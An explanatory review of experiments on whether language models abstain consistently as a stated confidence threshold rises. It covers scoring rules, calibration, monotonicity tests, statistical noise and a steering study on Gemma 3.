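# Do Aligned Language Models Abstain Consistently as the Confidence Threshold Rises? The Experimental Evidence

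## What it means to abstain at a confidence threshold

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. It can write a wrong answer to a factual question as fluently as a right one. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one can tell the model to answer only if it is at least 75% sure, and otherwise to say "I don't know". Declining to answer is called abstention, and the percentage is called the confidence threshold, or t. The model should abstain when its probability of being correct is below t. Experiments so far conflict on whether language models follow such instructions.

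Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Suppose a model's best answer is Michio Sugeno, and the model is 80% sure of it. With a threshold of 50% or 75%, it should give the name. With a threshold of 90%, it should say "I don't know", even though Michio Sugeno is the right answer, because the instruction depends on how sure the model is, not on whether the answer is correct. Only the threshold changes between the three prompts, so the model should switch from answering to abstaining once, as the threshold passes 80%, and abstain at every higher threshold.

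If a model is 60% sure of its answer to one question, 80% sure on a second and 95% sure on a third, it should answer all three at a 50% threshold. At 75% it should abstain on the first, and at 90% it should abstain on the first two. Over a large set of questions, the share of abstentions should therefore rise with the threshold.

Abstention can also mean choosing an opt-out option in a multiple-choice question, or asking for help. Hedging an answer is not abstaining. SimpleQA's grading has a "not attempted" category, which Wei and colleagues illustrate with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup (the answer is Wout Weghorst). Telling the user to look it up on the internet counts as not attempted, but naming both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk while admitting to not being totally sure counts as incorrect.

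Developers build language models in stages. The first, pretraining, teaches a model only to predict text and produces a pretrained model, or base model. Given the award question, a base model may write a name, or it may write another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. Further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences produces an instruction-tuned model, which treats the question as a request. Researchers often call such models "aligned", in a narrow sense that doesn't imply good values. A base model treats "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" as more text to continue, whereas an instruction-tuned model has at least been trained to follow instructions.

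### Confidence and calibration

Researchers have more than one way to put a number on how sure a model is. The simplest is to ask the model, and the percentage it gives is called its verbal confidence. Wei and colleagues prompted models for a best guess and a percentage, so a reply might read "Michio Sugeno, 80%".

Log-probability confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answer tokens. If a model facing a four-option question gives the token "B" a probability of 0.8, its confidence in B is 0.8. For free-form answers, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give a model a question and a candidate answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities that the next token is "True" or "False". If those were 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This confidence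 can differ from the one the model states. A model may write "95%" on a question where its token probabilities give 0.7.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A model that can only guess at a set of four-option questions is still perfectly calibrated if it gives every option 25%.

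Wei and colleagues found that models' accuracy rose with their stated confidence but was consistently well below it. The token probabilities of pretrained models can be much better calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model is well calibrated and that the model is less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward).

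They also give a reason to expect pretraining to produce calibrated models. If a model systematically put too much probability on the texts it rated most likely, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower its prediction error. Pretraining minimises that error, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with little of the bias. The argument covers only one coarse kind of miscalibration, and it no longer applies once later training optimises a different objective.

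### From a scoring rule to a threshold

A threshold can be stated outright, or it can follow from the way someone scores the answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points. If the model's chance of being correct is c, the expected score of answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−L) = c − (1 − c)L.

Abstaining is worth zero, so answering pays when c − (1 − c)L is at least zero. Collecting the terms in c gives c(1 + L) ≥ L, and hence

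c ≥ L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t = L/(1 + L), which rearranges to L = t/(1 − t). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With L = 3, a model that is 70% confident has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

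With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Most tests of language models work this way. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied their paper, shows how this can affect rankings. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. With a penalty of 1, the average scores are −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and with a penalty of 3 they are −2.01 and −0.56. A program that always abstained would score 0, higher than both models under either penalty.

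That exercise applies a penalty after the answers are collected. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does the same to commercial systems that look up documents before answering. Its penalty of 4 implies a threshold of 80%, but the systems received only the questions, with no description of the scoring. Such a test measures how a product abstains as shipped, but it cannot show whether the product would abstain more if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

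A scoring rule can reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If we add L to each of the original scores of 1, −L and 0, then divide by 1 + L, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns L/(1 + L), which is t. Answering has an expected score of c and abstaining has a certain score of t, so the model should answer when c is at least t. This gives the same decision as the original scores on every question, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes which choice is best.

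Terven and colleagues use another version, which scores a correct answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores a correct answer 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. These scores stay bounded, whereas the plain penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. At t = 0.75 the four versions compare as follows.

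| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Expected gain from answering at 70% | Expected gain from answering at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The two scoring rules agree on whether answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, but not on the size of the difference. The size doesn't matter on a single question, but it does when someone averages scores over several thresholds. Under the plain penalty, an error at t = 0.9 loses nine points and dominates the average, while under the reward for abstaining, any two outcomes differ by at most one point. The equivalence also assumes an agent that maximises its expected score. A language model receives the rule as text, and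 the algebra doesn't imply that "you lose 3 points" and "you earn 0.75 points for abstaining" will affect it in the same way.

### From Chow's rule to stated confidence targets

The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way to trade errors against rejections in pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes and can reject an input by declining to classify it. In a modern version, such as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a wrong classification has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a fixed loss. The best system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is no higher than 1 minus the rejection loss. A rejection loss of 0.25 thus gives a threshold of 75%. This is the reward-for-abstaining rule above, expressed in losses instead of gains.

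Work on Chow's rule has since grown into its own field, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues survey in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). Papers in the field disagree about how accurate the probabilities must be, which matters for language models. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing whether the most likely class's probability is above one minus the rejection cost. If the rejection cost is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

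To decide well at one fixed threshold, a system needs only to place its confidence on the correct side of it. If the threshold can take any value, any confidence level may fall close to it, so the system needs accurate probabilities across the whole range. This is the case for a language model whose users choose the threshold t.

Kalai and colleagues carried the idea over to the questions themselves. They propose to append an instruction to each question in a test, beginning "Answer only if you are > t confident", and to state in the same sentence that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Their suggested values of t are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

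Kalai and colleagues do not claim to have invented penalties for guessing. The Indian JEE, NEET and GATE examinations and, in earlier years, the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers and printed the marking scheme in the instructions. Research on language models had also penalised errors, but had largely left the penalty out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues object that no model can be best in general when the threshold is unstated, because a heavy penalty favours models that abstain more and a light one favours models that guess more. If the question states the threshold, a single model could be best at every value by adjusting when it abstains. A question that includes its scoring rule has an open rubric, and a 2026 experiment tested frontier models on such questions.

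A model has what the paper calls behavioral calibration if, for every stated confidence target, it says "I don't know" when its probability of being correct is below the target, and otherwise gives the most useful response in which it has at least that much confidence. The paper's definition says "greater" where it must mean "less"; Vempala states it correctly in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Wu and colleagues shorten the definition to answering if and only if p ≥ t, where p is the model's confidence and t is the target.

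The model has to behave as if it had compared a probability with t, but it does not have to report that probability. An outsider can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave this way. Their suggested instruction states both the threshold and the penalty, but an experiment can use either alone. A model told only the penalty has to work out the threshold, so it might fail because of an arithmetic error.

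### Why confidence and abstention can come apart

A well-calibrated model can still fail to abstain when it should, because calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy, not whether the model acts on its confidence. Suppose a model's token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it answers every question regardless of the instruction. At t = 0.9, it still gives a name to which it assigns 80% probability. The model remains calibrated because 80% of such answers are right, but it should have abstained because 80% is below the threshold.

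A base model that has no information about someone's birthday may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but any date the model writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Later training can teach the model to write "I don't know", but training that rewards only correct answers teaches it to guess. A researcher can compute a confidence from the token probabilities, but whether the model writes "I don't know" may not depend on that number.

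Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that its probability estimates are accurate. They separate three steps: finding a score that distinguishes likely from unlikely answers, turning that score into a calibrated probability, and comparing the probability with the threshold t. In their answer filter, code outside the model makes the comparison, so an answer withheld at one threshold is also withheld at every higher one. This consistency is not guaranteed when the model itself reads t in its instructions, and training does not necessarily produce it. When Wu and colleagues rewarded a model according to the threshold stated in each prompt, its refusals hardly varied with t.

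Conversely, a badly calibrated model can still follow thresholds in the right order. Suppose a model's real chances of answering three questions correctly are 55%, 65% and 80%, but its confidence is 70%, 85% and 95%. If it compares that inflated confidence with the threshold t, it abstains on none of them at 50%, on the first at 75%, and on the first two at 90%. With accurate confidence, it would have abstained on none, two and three. The overconfident model answers too often, but it abstains more as the threshold rises, starting with the questions it is least likely to get right.

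The same holds whenever a model's confidence increases with its real chance of being correct, even if the two differ. Let g(c) be the model's confidence when its real chance is c, with g increasing. The model abstains when g(c) is below t, which is equivalent to c being below some other threshold that rises with t. For the model above, a stated threshold of 75% is equivalent to a threshold between 55% and 65% on the real chance.

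A model can abstain consistently even if its confidence scores don't rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Suppose a model gave each question a fixed score based only on the question's length, and abstained whenever that score was below the threshold t. As t rose, each question would switch from answer to abstention at most once, so the abstention rate would never fall. But the answers the model withheld would be no more likely to be wrong than the ones it gave, except by coincidence.

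## How monotone abstention is measured

Someone who says that a model abstains consistently as the threshold rises may mean any of three things:

- The model is monotone in the threshold if the share of questions on which it abstains never falls as the stated threshold t rises.
- It is monotone in confidence if, at a fixed t, lower confidence never makes abstention less likely.
- It has a single switch if, on any given question, abstaining at one threshold means abstaining at every higher one.

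These are easy to confuse because a model that follows its instructions perfectly satisfies all of them. Suppose a less reliable model faces three questions at two thresholds.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | abstains | answers |
| Question 2 | answers | abstains |
| Question 3 | answers | abstains |
| Abstention rate | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The abstention rate doubles when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the model is monotone in aggregate. But on question 1 it abstained at 0.5, which implies a confidence below 50%, and answered at 0.7, which implies a confidence of at least 70%. A graph of the two rates would not show this inconsistency, so the model would appear to follow the threshold.

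If a model switches only once on each question, from answering to abstaining, as the threshold rises, its abstention rate never falls, because the set of withheld answers can only grow. The example shows that a rate that never falls doesn't guarantee a single switch on every question. A model can also be monotone in confidence at each threshold and still abstain less at a higher one. This happens if it withholds answers below 60% confidence when given a threshold of 50%, but only those below 40% when given a threshold of 90%.

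Together, though, the two weaker properties are enough. Suppose a model's confidence in each answer stays fixed and, at every threshold, the model abstains on exactly the questions it is least confident about. If it first withholds its 100 least confident answers and then its 300 least confident, the 300 include the original 100. A reversal like the one on question 1 therefore means the model's confidence changed between the prompts, or something other than confidence affected the decision.

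*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) builds tests on this reasoning, using "compliance" to mean much the same as behavioral calibration. A model's own probability of being correct can't be observed directly, so Moon checks two consequences of compliance. The share of questions answered cannot rise with t, and a question declined at one threshold cannot be answered at a higher one. Both checks assume that stating a threshold does not change the model's beliefs. If a demand for 90% certainty made a model recall an answer better, the model could be right to answer a question it had declined at a lower threshold.

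Passing the checks is necessary for compliance but not sufficient. The checks allow the abstention rate to stay the same as the threshold rises, so a model that answers everything at every threshold passes, as does one that always abstains. An experiment also has to report how much the rate changes.

### Counting reversals

The most direct data come from a threshold sweep, which repeats the same questions and changes only the stated confidence threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave language models 1,000 four-option questions at 11 thresholds, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each question therefore produces a sequence of 11 decisions to answer or abstain. Of the 2,048 possible sequences, only 12 are monotone, meaning that once the model abstains, it also abstains at every higher threshold. There are 12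 because the first abstention can come at any of the 11 thresholds or never.

Moon reports the share of questions whose decisions break this pattern. With five thresholds, the share averaged 13.5% and ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training). When the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the share ranged from 0.2% to 7.6%. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the restricted prompts covered only three thresholds. Coin-flip decisions would break the pattern on 50% of questions with three thresholds and on 81% with five. The checkpoints also abstained on about nine questions in ten under the restricted prompt, so there were few opportunities for reversals.

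The count also depends on what the grader treats as an abstention. Moon's main grader is a language model that judges the content of the whole reply. A stricter rule counts a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contains an abstention phrase. Under that rule, the share of broken patterns was 32.2% to 53.7% for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3% for all the others.

### The fitted decision rule

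Kumaran and colleagues summarise a whole sweep with a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for a yes-or-no outcome. With the threshold T and the confidence C both in per cent, it is

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b_T·T + b_C·C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A computer chooses the three coefficients that best fit the observed decisions. If the model responds in the right direction, b_T is positive and b_C is negative. The coefficients are hard to interpret as they stand, so the paper converts them into quantities measured in percentage points. The model is equally likely to answer and to abstain when the expression in brackets is zero. Solving for T gives the 50% point:

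T₅₀ = −b₀/b_T − (b_C/b_T)·C = shift + scale × C.

The scale, −b_C/b_T, is the number of points of threshold that one point of confidence offsets. The shift, −b₀/b_T, is a constant bias towards answering (if positive) or abstaining (if negative). The policy temperature, τ = 1/b_T, describes how soft the switch is, and has nothing to do with the sampling temperature that controls randomness in a model's output. In these terms, the curve becomes

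P(abstain) = σ((T − T₅₀)/τ).

An ideal model has a shift of 0, a scale of 1 and a policy temperature close to 0, so it switches abruptly from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes its confidence. A hypothetical model might instead have a shift of −20, a scale of 1.2 and a policy temperature of 10. When its confidence is 80%, its 50% point, the threshold at which it abstains half the time, is 1.2 × 80 − 20 = 76%. It abstains 73% of the time at a threshold of 86%, and 88% of the time at 96%. When its confidence is 50%, its 50% point is 40%.

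The shift is misleading on its own because it is the 50% point at a confidence of zero, and on a four-option question the most likely option always has a probability of at least 25%. This model starts to favour abstaining too early by 4 points at 80% confidence and by 10 points at 50%, but never by the full 20-point shift.

Kumaran and colleagues also include a term for question difficulty, scored as the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered correctly. A 50% point calculated without that term applies to questions GPT-4o never answered correctly. The paper's 50% points at 80% confidence match the calculation without the term. For DeepSeek, one of the paper's four models, adding the term at average difficulty would raise the 50% point by about 20 points.

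The fitted curve cannot show a failure of monotonicity, because it is monotone by construction. If b_T is positive, the fitted probability of abstaining always rises with T, at every level of confidence, even if the real rate fell between thresholds of 60% and 70%. In the three-question example, a logistic curve in T alone, with a 50% point of 60 and a policy temperature of 14.4, passes exactly through the rates of 1/3 and 2/3, even though one of the three questions switched the wrong way.

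A high policy temperature could mean that the model wavers on individual questions, or that it switches once per question from answering to abstaining, at a threshold that the researcher's measure of confidence predicts poorly. Researchers can distinguish the two by looking at the model's decisions on each question as the threshold rises. They can also check the raw abstention rates at each threshold for a dip.

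### Policy consistency, regret and AUROC

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ask whether each decision is the right one given the confidence that the model states. Their prompts give a penalty L for wrong answers, which implies a threshold t. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model follows the rule of answering exactly when its confidence c is at least t:

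policy consistency = (number of decisions that match the rule)/(number of questions).

This treats a near miss and a gross error alike. Regret measures the size of the error, as the expected score of the best decision minus the expected score of the actual one. The expected score of answering, c − (1 − c)L, can be rewritten as (1 + L)(c − t), and abstaining scores 0. A wrong decision therefore has a regret of (1 + L)·|c − t|, and a right decision has none. Because the factor 1 + L makes regret grow with the penalty, Wang and colleagues divide by it:

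normalized regret = |c − t| if the decision breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model states confidences of 60%, 80% and 95% on three questions and answers all of them whatever the penalty. At t = 0.5, its policy consistency is 100%. At t = 0.75, it should have withheld the 60% answer, so its consistency is 67% and its average normalized regret is 0.15/3 = 0.05. At t = 0.9, it should also have withheld the 80% answer, so its consistency falls to 33% and its average normalized regret rises to (0.3 + 0.1)/3 = 0.13. The model answered every question at all three thresholds, so high consistency at a low threshold is not evidence that it responds to the threshold. A model that states 99% confidence in everything can answer every question and still score 100% at any threshold up to 0.99.

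Neither consistency nor regret tests monotonicity. A model that always acts as if the threshold were 10 points higher than stated can satisfy all three claims and still have imperfect consistency and positive regret. Both measures also treat the model's stated confidence as accurate. An overconfident model can therefore have zero regret while losing points on every question, so Wang and colleagues separately report the scores that models earned.

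AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates two groups. For abstention, it is the chance that a randomly chosen answered question has higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(C_answered > C_withheld) + ½·P(C_answered = C_withheld).

If a model answers at confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and abstains at 0.8 and 0.4, there are six pairs of one answered and one unanswered question. The answered question has the higher confidence in four of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. Chance level is 0.5, and 1 means that confidence separates the two groups perfectly. Researchers also use AUROC to compare correct answers with wrong ones, which measures how well confidence tracks correctness, not how the model uses it. Both comparisons depend only on how confidence ranks the questions. Kumaran and colleagues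 note that recalibrating confidence by temperature scaling therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the ranking.

The abstention version must be calculated separately at each threshold. A model that follows the threshold perfectly will answer a question at 60% confidence when t = 0.5 and withhold an answer at 80% confidence when t = 0.9. Both decisions are right, but pooling the two thresholds would count the pair against the model.

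| Measure | Monotone in the threshold | Monotone in confidence | Single switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate at each threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Abstention rate at each threshold, by confidence band | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decisions on each question across thresholds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fitted logistic rule | Overall direction only | Overall direction only | No |
| Policy consistency, normalized regret | Only if perfect at every threshold | Only if perfect | Only if perfect at every threshold |
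| AUROC at one threshold | No | Strength of the ordering | No |

The entries for policy consistency and regret assume that confidence is measured once per question. If the model states a new confidence at each penalty, it can follow the rule every time and still abstain at one penalty but answer at a higher one.

### Noise and paired tests

Observed abstention rates fluctuate by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger pool and gives the standard error of a rate p over n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 40% abstention rate, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points over 1,000 questions and 4.3 points over 128, the number that Wang and colleagues used at each penalty on two of their three datasets. If the true rate is the same at two thresholds, the observed rate will fall about half the time, so requiring that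 it never fall is too strict for real data.

Suppose the rate goes from 40% to 42% over 1,000 questions when the threshold rises. If different questions were used at each threshold, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and the difference would be only 0.9 standard errors from zero (z = 0.9). But a sweep asks the same questions each time, so a researcher can look at the questions that changed. Say 60 switched from answering to abstaining, 40 switched back, and 900 stayed the same. If the threshold had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and

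z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2.

Miller recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and his formula gives the same value here. The result is borderline because z = 2 just passes the conventional cutoff of 1.96, but the exact probability of a split at least this uneven is 5.7%.

The test checks whether abstention rose overall. Whatever its result, there are still 40 reversals, some or all of which may be noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to one question, and finds that the noise in answers is usually larger when two models are compared on the same test. One way to measure this noise is to compare a model with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in a null test on two samples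 from the same model. In a threshold sweep, the equivalent is to repeat the questions at one threshold. If about 80 decisions change between the repeats, 40 in each direction, noise alone could account for the 40 reversals.

Repeating an identical prompt is uninformative when the model always picks its most likely token, as most of the models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments and in Moon's did, because the reply is then the same or nearly the same each time. But a new threshold changes the text of the prompt, and a small change of wording can change a close decision. Rewording the prompt while keeping the threshold fixed would therefore give a better baseline. Another option is to record the probability that the model gives to the abstention token, so that a move from 51% to 49% counts as a tiny change instead of a full reversal.

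Repeating questions also makes the uncertainty of fitted curves harder to estimate. Kumaran and colleagues' tables describe 11,000 independent trials for most models, but these are 1,000 questions, each asked 11 times. They acknowledge in their methods section that the standard errors may be slightly too small. In the worst case, all 11 decisions on a question carry the same information about the effect of confidence, and the standard error should be √11, or about 3.3, times larger. For GPT-4o, that would reduce the z value for confidence from 34 to about 10, which is still very strong evidence of an effect. Weaker effects might no longer be statistically significant. Moon uses a common remedy, which is to resample whole questions with all their decisions when calculating the uncertainty.

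### When to measure confidence

Testing whether abstention is monotone in confidence requires a measure of confidence that the decision to abstain hasn't altered. Kumaran and colleagues therefore measured confidence beforehand, using prompts that offered four options and mentioned neither a threshold nor abstention. They then used this measure to predict whether the model abstained when the prompt included a threshold and the option to abstain.

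Confidence taken from the later prompts is partly circular. Token probabilities add up to 1, so if a model gives 0.7 to the option that means "abstain", the four real options share the remaining 0.3, and confidence in them is low because the model is abstaining. When Kumaran and colleagues used confidence from the earlier prompts, GPT-4o's abstention had a correlation of 0.63 with the threshold and −0.69 with confidence. When they used confidence from the later prompts, the correlations were 0.11 and −0.91. The threshold then seemed to have almost no influence of its own, because the later confidence already reflected it.

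Wang and colleagues instead asked for a confidence and a decision in the same reply, after showing the model the penalty. The average stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, which is some evidence that the penalty didn't bias it. But on a particular question, the model could still adjust its stated confidence to match its decision to answer. Replies that abstain may also include no confidence at all.

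Measuring confidence beforehand also has a drawback, because the model's top answer may change afterwards. In Kumaran and colleagues' threshold prompts, GPT-4o's original choice was still the most likely real option in 81.6% of trials. In the rest, the recorded confidence was for an answer that was no longer the most likely, which can make a consistent model look erratic.

In one experiment, Moon supplies the confidence instead of measuring it. The prompt contains the model's earlier answer, a stated probability that it is correct, the scoring rule, and a question about whether to submit the answer or abstain. Even then, in two of the four model families, the model's own assessment of the answer influenced the decision about as much as the stated probability did.

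## Abstention when no threshold is stated

The simplest test of abstention lets a model decline to answer without telling it how confident it must be to answer. The test can show whether the model abstains when its confidence is low, but the researcher has to infer the model's threshold from its choices. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test within a four-phase experiment. Phase 1 measured confidence with no option to abstain, Phase 2 repeated the questions with that option, Phase 3 altered one model's internal activity to see whether its abstentions changed, and Phase 4 varied the stated confidence threshold.

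### Confidence first, then a way out

SimpleQA's questions are open-ended, so the team had a small language model, Gemma 3 12B, write three wrong options for each of 1,000 questions. One was similar to the right answer, one was dissimilar and one was unrelated. For a question about the Frank Rosenblatt Award, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer, with his first name anglicised), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In Phase 1, the model being tested replied with a digit from 1 to 4.

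The models' log-probability confidence was too high, so Kumaran and colleagues recalibrated it by temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant. They chose each model's constant on another 1,000 questions to bring confidence as close as possible to accuracy. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. With only two options, dividing by 4.1 would turn a raw probability of 99% into 75%, while dividing by 29.3 would give 54%. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its own answer and had it rate, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", how likely the answer was to be right.

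Phase 2 added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt gave no threshold, but it encouraged abstention by telling the model to be very careful, warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and advising it to choose 5 if no answer was clearly correct. Every question actually had a correct option. A model might therefore choose 5 because it was unsure who had won the award, or because it had high confidence in a wrong name that wasn't listed and so rejected all four options.

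GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, about five points higher than in Phase 1. If it would otherwise have repeated its Phase 1 answers, about 337 of the 566 answers it withheld, or 60%, would have been correct.

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve that predicts abstention in Phase 2 from confidence in Phase 1. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time with no stated threshold. They estimated it at about 77% for GPT-4o, with a policy temperature of about 20 points. On that curve, GPT-4o abstains on 73% of questions at 57% confidence and still abstains on 27% at 97% confidence.

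The 77% figure is uncertain because the paper reports two sets of coefficients that are hard to reconcile. For the curve that uses confidence alone, the intercept is 2.746 and the slope is −4.871, which put the 50% point at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. A larger fit gives about 77% when its several weak predictors are set to their averages, but adding weak predictors shouldn't move the 50% point by 20 percentage points. The slope, which determines whether abstention is monotone in confidence, is about the same in both fits.

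### Does confidence beat other explanations?

A model might abstain on questions that look hard without using anything like confidence. The weak predictors in the larger fit were included to test this possibility. They were question difficulty, a retrieval score (how closely the summaries found by a Wikipedia search matched the question), and a set of ten numbers summarising the question's meaning and wording.

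Confidence predicted abstention much better than difficulty, wording or the retrieval score did. A pseudo-R² of 0 means a predictor does no better than always predicting the average abstention rate, and 1 would be a perfect prediction. Confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for the ten wording numbers together and 0.005 for the retrieval score. When all the predictors were fitted together, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the next strongest predictor.

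The other predictors were fairly weak, though. The Wikipedia search failed on 320 of the 1,000 questions, which all received a score of zero, and the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the full numerical description of the questions. Confidence was the best predictor tested, but a pseudo-R² of 0.106 is low, and most of GPT-4o's pattern of abstention remained unexplained.

The model's verbal confidence explained some of the remaining variation in abstention. Adding it to a fit that already included log-probability confidence and the other predictors raised GPT-4o's pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215, and it also improved the fit for every other model in the analysis. This is odd because verbal confidence was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence.

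The team could also read Gemma 3 27B's internal activity just before the model answered in Phase 1, when it couldn't abstain. That activity predicted abstention in Phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.77, even after they removed what both kinds of confidence could predict. They don't know what the extra information is.

### Four models, and one left out

| Model | Correct in Phase 1 | Abstained in Phase 2 | Correct among answered | Implicit threshold | Policy temperature |
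|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38.6% | 18 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% | 18 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% | 22 |

(The fourth column follows from the shares of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen the paper prints 60.5% and 73.1%, which don't match its own shares.)

All four models abstained more when they were less confident, and the size of the effect was similar. When confidence rose by ten points, the odds of abstaining fell by 43% in Gemma, 42% in DeepSeek, 39% in GPT-4o and 36% in Qwen. The models differed far more in the confidence level at which they switched from mostly abstaining to mostly answering. For Gemma, that level was below 40%, compared with the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options.

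An implicit threshold is a point on the recalibrated scale, so a different scaling constant would move it without changing any decisions. This may partly explain why DeepSeek abstained much more than GPT-4o despite its slightly lower implicit threshold. Dividing by 29.3 squeezes DeepSeek's confidences together, so fewer of them end up above 74%.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of their analyses because it abstained on only 4% of the Phase 2 questions, or about 40. Llama may have abstained on the questions where it was least confident, which would make its abstention monotone in confidence with a very low implicit threshold, or its abstentions may have been unrelated to confidence. The finding that confidence predicted abstention "in every case" therefore applies only to models that abstained fairly often under this prompt.

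### Steering Gemma's confidence

Phase 2 shows a correlation between confidence and abstention, but a hidden feature of the questions could lower confidence and separately raise abstention. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues intervened directly, using activation steering. As a language model processes a prompt, it carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer for each token. Steering adds another list of numbers, called a direction, to the residual stream during the computation. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model.

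They built the directions as follows:

1. They ran Phase 2 prompts, on questions set aside for the purpose, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answered.
2. They kept only the trials in which Gemma chose a real option and was right, so that the direction wouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.
3. They ranked these trials by margin, meaning confidence in the best real option minus confidence in the abstention option.
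4. From the 75 highest and the 75 lowest margins they picked 25 each, balanced so that the digits 1 to 4 came up about equally often. Average confidence was 0.64 in the high group and 0.29 in the low group.
5. They averaged the recordings in each group and subtracted the low average from the high one. The result is the high-confidence direction, and its negative is the low-confidence direction.
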